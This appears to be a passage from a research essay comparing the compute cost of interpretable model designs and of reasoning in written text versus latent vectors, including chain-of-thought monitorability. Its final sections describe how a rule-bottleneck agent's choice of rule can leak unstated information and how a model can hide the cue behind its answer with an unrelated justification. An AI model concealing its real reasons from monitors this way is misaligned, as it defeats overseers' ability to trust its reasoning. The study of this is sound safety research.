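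### What happened without the residual

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs ran the most informative experiment on a strict bottleneck to choose their design. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and removed the residual, so that the output layer received only k + u. The loss was higher throughout training than with the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four options, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. They kept the residual because of this penalty and because they didn't know how it would change at larger scale.

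The model that did so badly still had three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one. A strict bottleneck would remove those too, leaving a garbling of k + u, so with the same labelled concepts its lowest achievable loss could be no better. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect that a strict version of Steerling loses much capability, although it doesn't measure how much. Some of the damage may also come from the model's design, which confined the unlabelled part to 256 independent directions out of 2,304 to save memory. A version with more directions might have done better.

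The kind of concept seems a more likely reason for the lost capability than a shortage of bits. A shortage is unlikely because choosing 32 active concepts from 33,732 allows about 2^364 combinations, while the model's vocabulary has only about 100,000 tokens. But most of the labelled concepts are topics, and each label applies to a whole passage, typically 150 tokens or more. If the concept values carried only what the labels mean, they would be the same for every word of a passage. A topic such as ranked-choice voting doesn't determine whether the next word is "the" or "of". A strict bottleneck for predicting text would also need named concepts for grammar, position and exact wording.

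### ParityTransformer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, restrict a different part of the network. A transformer alternates between *attention* layers, which move information between positions in the text, and *MLP* layers, which process each position separately. In the ParityTransformer, every MLP receives its input through a sparse code, which picks a few features from a very large dictionary and rebuilds the input from those alone.

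Such a dictionary normally takes too much memory to put in every layer, because each feature has a direction with thousands of numbers. The ParityTransformer calculates the directions instead of storing them. Each feature has a binary index, and each number in its direction is positive if certain bits of the index contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. For feature 6, which is 110 in binary, a number that depends on the first two bits is positive because they contain two ones, and a number that depends on the last two bits is negative because they contain one. With a suitable choice of bits, any two directions are almost at right angles, so the features interfere little with each other.

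The network also scores only part of the dictionary. It scores a first group of features, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the "children" of those. Some versions repeat this for a third level.

These features start without names, so people or language models have to work out afterwards what each one means. The features scored 0.80 on an automated test of how well this works, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary models. They were better for interventions, as the researchers could change the model's answer on three standard test behaviours by editing fewer features. The restriction applies only to the MLPs, so attention layers still read the full internal state, which bypasses each MLP.

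To estimate the multiplier, Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens, then trained ordinary models of the same size until their loss was within 1% of the ParityTransformers' loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model needed 3 billion tokens, a ratio of 6.7. The ParityTransformer also takes longer per token, so the total compute multiplier is the token ratio times the ratio of time per token.

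| Model | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of time per token | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8 |
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 14 |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19 |

The reported multiplier for models with 1.3 billion parameters is 8 to 14. Measurements at that size give 8 for the two-level model, but the 14 seems to depend on at least one figure from the small models.

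Each estimate also comes from one pair of models instead of two fitted curves. A 1% mismatch in loss can correspond to a difference of nearly 20% in compute, and the mismatches here are about 0.7% for the two-level models. The choice of baseline matters more. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, while efficient training usually takes closer to twenty. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, which would raise the multiplier. The ratio of tokens was lower for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

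### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) describes a training procedure that restricts the connections between units. After every training step, it sets all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one idea over many units. The procedure also limits activations, though less strictly, allowing only one in four to be non-zero.

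The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss low. The parts that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those left in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. In one model, the quotation-mark task needed 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention layer copies that record to the end of the string.

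Understanding a circuit this completely can show how it will fail. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues state that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train and to run, than ordinary models of comparable capability. They list this range among the method's limitations and don't derive it in the main text, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the extra compute is due to hardware and training methods. Today's chips are built for dense matrices and gain little from scattered zeros, and many units stop activating during training. Better software could lower the multiplier,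 but the researchers doubt that this kind of sparse network will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its capability and its interpretability. Interpretability therefore doesn't have to fall as these models improve, but the larger network takes more compute. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) later supported the claim that sparsity makes a model's parts readable. It found that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

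### Passing GPT-4 through a sparse autoencoder

An older estimate came from a model that had already been trained. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

This method needs only one scaling curve. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, measure the loss, and look up how much compute an ordinary model needs to reach it. But GPT-4 wasn't trained on the reconstructions, so a model trained with the autoencoder in place might have had a lower loss. Substituting reconstructions at every layer would probably have raised the loss further. The result was an early sign that a list of sparse features leaves out much of what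 a large model uses.

### Why these multipliers can't be ranked

| Design | What it restricts | What escapes the named concepts | Multiplier | At fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Nothing when in use, because the residual restores h | Unlabelled concepts and the residual | None reported | – |
| ParityTransformer | The input to each MLP | Everything, since features have no assigned names | 8 to 14 | 16 to 20 months |
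| Weight-sparse transformer | Connections between units | Everything, since units have no assigned names | 100 to 1,000 | 34 to 52 months |
| GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder | Activations at one layer | Everything, since features have no assigned names | About 10 | About 17 months |

The multipliers in the table measure different kinds of compute, so they don't show that sparse features need ten times less compute than sparse weights. The ParityTransformer's multiplier combines tokens with running time on particular chips, and the GPT-4 figure comes from an existing scaling curve. The range for weight-sparse models includes the inefficiency of current software, so better software could change it without weakening the restriction on the weights. The models also differ in size by orders of magnitude and predict different kinds of text.

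None of the four designs makes a model act only on concepts that people have defined. People have to work out what the parts of the ParityTransformer and the weight-sparse models do after training, and some of those parts may never correspond to anything a person can name. The multipliers for these models could be higher or lower than that of a strict concept bottleneck. Steerling has named concepts but constrains the model less than a strict bottleneck with the same concepts would, so if Steerling needs little extra compute, that is only weak evidence that the strict version would too.

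### Loss on text and an agent's value

Even a reliable multiplier for loss might not apply to an agent's reward, because the average loss weights every token equally, while a decision may depend on only one. Suppose an agent knows where the prize is in the four-box problem and writes a 20-token report that ends with the box number. One restriction adds 0.05 to the loss on every token but never changes the box number, so the agent still earns 1. Another restriction affects only the last token, where the agent gives equal probability to the right box and a wrong one. That token's loss rises by 0.69, which raises the average by only 0.035, but the agent's expected reward falls to 0.5.

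During the second half of Steerling's first training run, its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The loss stayed roughly flat, so anyone following only the loss would have missed the decline. Madsen and colleagues traced it to a training schedule that hid too much of the text. Further training with a gentler schedule and a different mix of data raised the score from 30% to 46%.

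Matching two models on loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities either. Mack and colleagues trained one version of the ParityTransformer with extra training objectives to make its features easier to interpret. Its loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary model's. It was slightly better on HellaSwag (37.6% against 37.0%) but worse at predicting the last word of a passage (26.4% against 29.3%).

A compute multiplier measured on text prediction could be too high or too low for an agent. Predicting text takes far more detail than most decisions do. An agent that decides whether to approve a refund may need only a few facts about the customer and the purchase, so a bottleneck that makes its writing much worse could leave that decision unchanged. But in a long task, a rare mistake about one important fact can spoil every later step while barely changing the average loss. Measuring the multiplier for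 agents would require giving models with and without the bottleneck the same agent training, then fitting task reward against compute for each. The experiments on Steerling, the ParityTransformer and weight-sparse transformers didn't do this.

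## Estimating the cost of reasoning in written language

Most language-model agents already pass part of their thinking through readable text, called a *chain of thought*, which they write before they act. To write each token, the network turns a vector of several thousand numbers into a choice of one token, and only that token becomes its next input. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes *latent reasoning*, which skips this decoding step and feeds the vector itself back in, so the model writes text only for its answer. Comparing the two methods gives an estimate of how much capability an agent loses by reasoning in words.

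### How much a token can carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. Readable prose carries much less per token, because most words are easy to predict. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, a token of ordinary text carries about 2.9 bits on average. If the model's internal vector for a token holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times the token's 16.6-bit limit.

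*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how much text is needed to reproduce a series of latent vectors without loss. The number of tokens per vector must grow in proportion to the vector's width divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the paper estimates 236 to 471 tokens per vector. The figure for the 8-billion model, 377, matches a calculation in which each of the vector's 4,096 numbers can take three values, so that a vector holds about 6,500 bits and a token from the model's vocabulary holds 17.2.

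But few tasks require a copy of the vector. An agent looking for a prize in one of four boxes needs only 2 bits to identify the box, however wide its vectors are. Latent vectors may also leave much of their capacity unused. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) tested several kinds of latent vector and found that fewer pairs of questions from the same task could be distinguished using these vectors than using the question embeddings.

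A model can write many tokens, and a thousand of them can carry up to 16,600 bits. The limit on a single token therefore doesn't determine how much capability a model loses by reasoning in text.

The model also uses its own earlier activations. As it writes, it stores intermediate results from every layer in a *key-value cache*, and each layer takes input from the stored results for all earlier positions. If the prompt says that the prize is in box 4, the agent can write "the number is even" and then name box 4. The written reasoning carries one bit about the prize's location, but the agent earns a reward of 1 because the cache holds information from the prompt.

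A long enough serial calculation has to pass through text, because information inside the network moves only upwards, from one layer to the next, and a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so if each layer performs one step and each step depends on the one before, a 100-step calculation has to pass through text at least twice. Written reasoning therefore restricts long serial calculations, but the model can use facts in the prompt without writing them out.

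### Formal comparisons of tokens and vectors

Theorists compare the two kinds of reasoning by counting steps, often on a task called *graph reachability*, in which the model gets a list of one-way links between points and must decide which of two points is reachable from the start.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) construct a two-layer transformer that solves this problem with continuous vectors. After c steps, its vector is the scaled sum of the codes for every point within c links of the start. Attention then finds all the links that begin at any of those points and adds the codes for the points where they end. Because one vector holds the whole search, the number of steps only has to match the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points. However, the model must be wide, since the vector needs at least one dimension per token in the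 vocabulary.

For text, Zhu and colleagues cite a method that takes on the order of n² tokens for n points. This was the best construction known at the time, and they leave open whether text needs that many tokens. Their theorem therefore compares two constructions and does not prove a lower bound for text.

In their experiment, a two-layer latent model was right almost every time on questions that took three or four links. A two-layer text model was right about 75% of the time and a 12-layer one 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the solutions in the training data listed only the best path, so the text models had no examples of a written search. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gave transformers a scratchpad long enough for a full search. They answered perfectly on loop-free graphs of every size tested, from 5 to 35 points.

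That paper also proves a lower bound for text, without unproved assumptions, for simplified transformers in which each attention head reads a single position. These transformers need a number of tokens proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points, and a written search achieves this bound. With 100 links and 32 points, that is on the order of 500 tokens.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove another lower bound for text, using a different simplification. In their model, each time the network produces a token, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually read tokens can cross any dividing line in the text. If the network writes too few tokens, they can construct two inputs that have different answers but give the network the same information at every step, so it writes the same text for both and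 gets one wrong. To avoid this, it must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the input's length. The bound applies to reachability and two other problems, including deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros.

An idealised transformer can count ones and zeros without writing anything, by averaging over the whole list, so the bound assumes that real models can't use such averages precisely. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three problems, which fits the prediction. The paper shows that reasoning in text can require a lot of computation, but it doesn't analyse continuous vectors, so it doesn't show that they would require less.

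Xu and Sato (2025) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors each have advantages. Vectors are better for work that can be done in parallel. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if each round adds pairs at the same time. In their constructions, text takes one step per operation, while vectors take one step per round. If the step budget grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, they prove that text can't solve some problems that vectors can. The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, that deeper circuits can compute more than shallower ones. If the budget grows as a power of the input size, text can solve the same yes-or-no problems as vectors by writing more.

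Reasoning in text has an advantage over latent reasoning in approximate counting. A model that picks its tokens at random can estimate a count by sampling, whereas Xu and Sato define latent reasoning as deterministic. They prove, under a standard assumption, that this kind of latent reasoning can't match text on some counting problems. The proof doesn't cover latent methods that add random noise.

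Among small models trained on graphs with 32 points, the latent model reached 99.0% accuracy with six passes through its network, while the text model reached 88.2% with 32 written steps and 100% with 64. The difference in step counts overstates how much less computation the latent model uses, because each latent pass reprocesses the entire sequence.

### Latent models against matched text models

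*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because it uses the same base models and training problems for latent and written reasoning. The latent model, LOTUS, usually has 150 blank positions after the question. The network processes all of them together, feeds the results back in and repeats this six times. During training, each position also has to predict one token of a written solution. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The earlier latent method in the table is CODI with SIM-CoT, which produces its vectors one after another.

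| Model size | Text | LOTUS | Earlier latent method | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.7% | 44.1% | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| 1 billion | 58.4% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 28.8% |
| 3 billion | 71.5% | 70.0% | 62.3% | 38.3% |

At the two larger sizes, reasoning in text does not reduce accuracy on this test, and it beats the earlier latent method by a growing margin. On three other sets of maths problems, the largest LOTUS model averaged 63.9% and the text model 62.1%.

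The clearer disadvantage of text is that it is slower. At 3 billion parameters, reasoning took the text model 339 milliseconds per question and LOTUS 133. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare calculations, the times were 964 and 141 milliseconds, with almost equal accuracy (68.4% and 68.1%). LOTUS is faster because a chip can handle many positions in parallel, so the times don't imply that text takes more computation. Most of the bare calculations fit into LOTUS's 150 positions, and LOTUS processes each position at least six times, while a text model processes each token once.

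*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer latent model, which reached 97% of the text model's accuracy and answered 3.9 times as fast.

The best evidence that reasoning in text lowers accuracy comes from *Latent-GRPO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason in latent vectors instead. Each vector is a weighted average of the embeddings of several likely tokens, with random noise in the weights. On four sets of hard maths problems, these models scored 4.27 points higher on average than models given the same kind of training with text, and their reasoning chains were 3.3 times shorter. Two of the sets come from AIME, an American maths competition, and have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either set raises the average by 0.8 points. The experiments used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters,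 far smaller than leading agents.

Whether written or latent reasoning scores higher also depends on the task. In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) report that latent reasoning scored 97.0% on ProsQA, the source of Zhu and colleagues' reachability questions, but only 34.1% on GSM8K. They argue that this is because a vector can keep several options open, which helps with searching, but small errors build up in calculations that need a firm choice at each step.

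### Teams that exchange activations

In a team of language models, text is usually also the channel between agents. LatentMAS, the system that Zou and colleagues built from Qwen3 models, replaces the messages with key-value caches. A planner, a critic and a refiner each take up to 80 latent steps and hand their caches on, and a solver writes the answer. The system needs no extra training. These are some of the results against a text team with the same roles:

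| Task | Model size | Text team | Latent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 89.8%, 3,172 tokens | 88.2%, 607 tokens |
| GSM8K | 14 billion | 93.8%, 3,324 tokens | 95.2%, 644 tokens |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8 billion | 75.0%, 4,260 tokens | 75.3%, 1,555 tokens |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 14 billion | 81.1%, 5,934 tokens | 86.5%, 2,042 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 8 billion | 53.3%, 38,596 tokens | 56.7%, 8,953 tokens |

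The latent teams wrote far fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast on average, but their gains in accuracy were small. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.8% for this arrangement, although the accuracies in its tables differ by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. The difference on AIME 2024 is a single question.

It's also doubtful that the gains come from thoughts that text couldn't convey. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiving agent the cache from a different question. On MedQA, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.8%, against 75.2% with the right cache. Filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but which question the cache came from made little difference.

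The result reversed when only the sender knew the relevant facts. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The 8-billion-parameter model was always correct with the right cache, but with a cache built from irrelevant pairs it was correct about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. Caches can therefore carry specific facts, but standard benchmarks hardly require them to, so results on those benchmarks are weak evidence of what agents lose by communicating in text. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare caches with text messages on this task, but the receiver answered perfectly when the facts were in its prompt, which suggests that text would have been enough.

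### OpenAI's monitorability tax

A developer can also choose how much of the reasoning happens in text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares large models that write little with smaller models that write more. The researchers trained a family of models across two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort and matched them by average score on science, maths and programming tests. A smaller model with more written reasoning could often reach about the same score as a larger one at low effort, and its behaviour was easier to predict from its text. It used more compute to produce each answer, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a *monitorability tax*. (The announcement also uses the term for a small loss in capability.)

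Compute per answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with a tenth of the parameters that writes 30 times as many tokens would use about three times the compute. These numbers are illustrative, since the announcement gives no single multiplier. OpenAI trained each model once and tested tasks similar to those in training, so the tax could differ for other training runs or other kinds of tasks. A multiplier for compute per answer would also be hard to compare with the multipliers for interpretable networks, which mostly concern training compute. Both models in OpenAI's comparison reason in text, so the tax measures the effect of moving more of the work into text and doesn't show what an agent loses by using text at all.

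### Text that leaves out the reason for the action

A *rule-bottleneck agent* must state a rule before it acts. At each step, a language model proposes several rules, a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks one, and the language model then chooses an action and explains it. Training rewards both good results and rules that the language model rates as good explanations. In tests on allocating limited resources, these agents were competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

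But the choice of rule can itself carry information that the rule doesn't mention. Suppose an agent looking for the prize has two rules:

- If the number is even, name box 2. Otherwise, name box 1.
- If the number is even, name box 4. Otherwise, name box 3.

Both rules refer only to whether the number is even. If the policy that picks the rule sees the exact box, it can use the second rule whenever the number is greater than 2, and the agent earns 1 instead of 0.5, the most it could earn knowing only whether the number is even. This is a form of leakage, even though every rule is readable and the agent follows it exactly.

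Free-form reasoning can leave out the fact that decided the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a medical question whose prompt contained a cue towards one answer. The original model gave that answer and cited the cue as its reason. A version trained to reason briefly gave the same answer but justified it with a clinical argument instead. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states usually explain a model's reasoning better than its text does. It makes an exception for tasks that force the model to write down its intermediate steps, where the text may determine the answer.

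A small loss of capability from written reasoning doesn't show that a strict concept bottleneck would also cause only a small loss, because the text models in these experiments could still consult the whole question while they answered. Each agent in the text teams also received the question along with the previous agent's message. To measure the loss from a strict bottleneck, researchers would need to have a separate model choose the action using only the written concepts.
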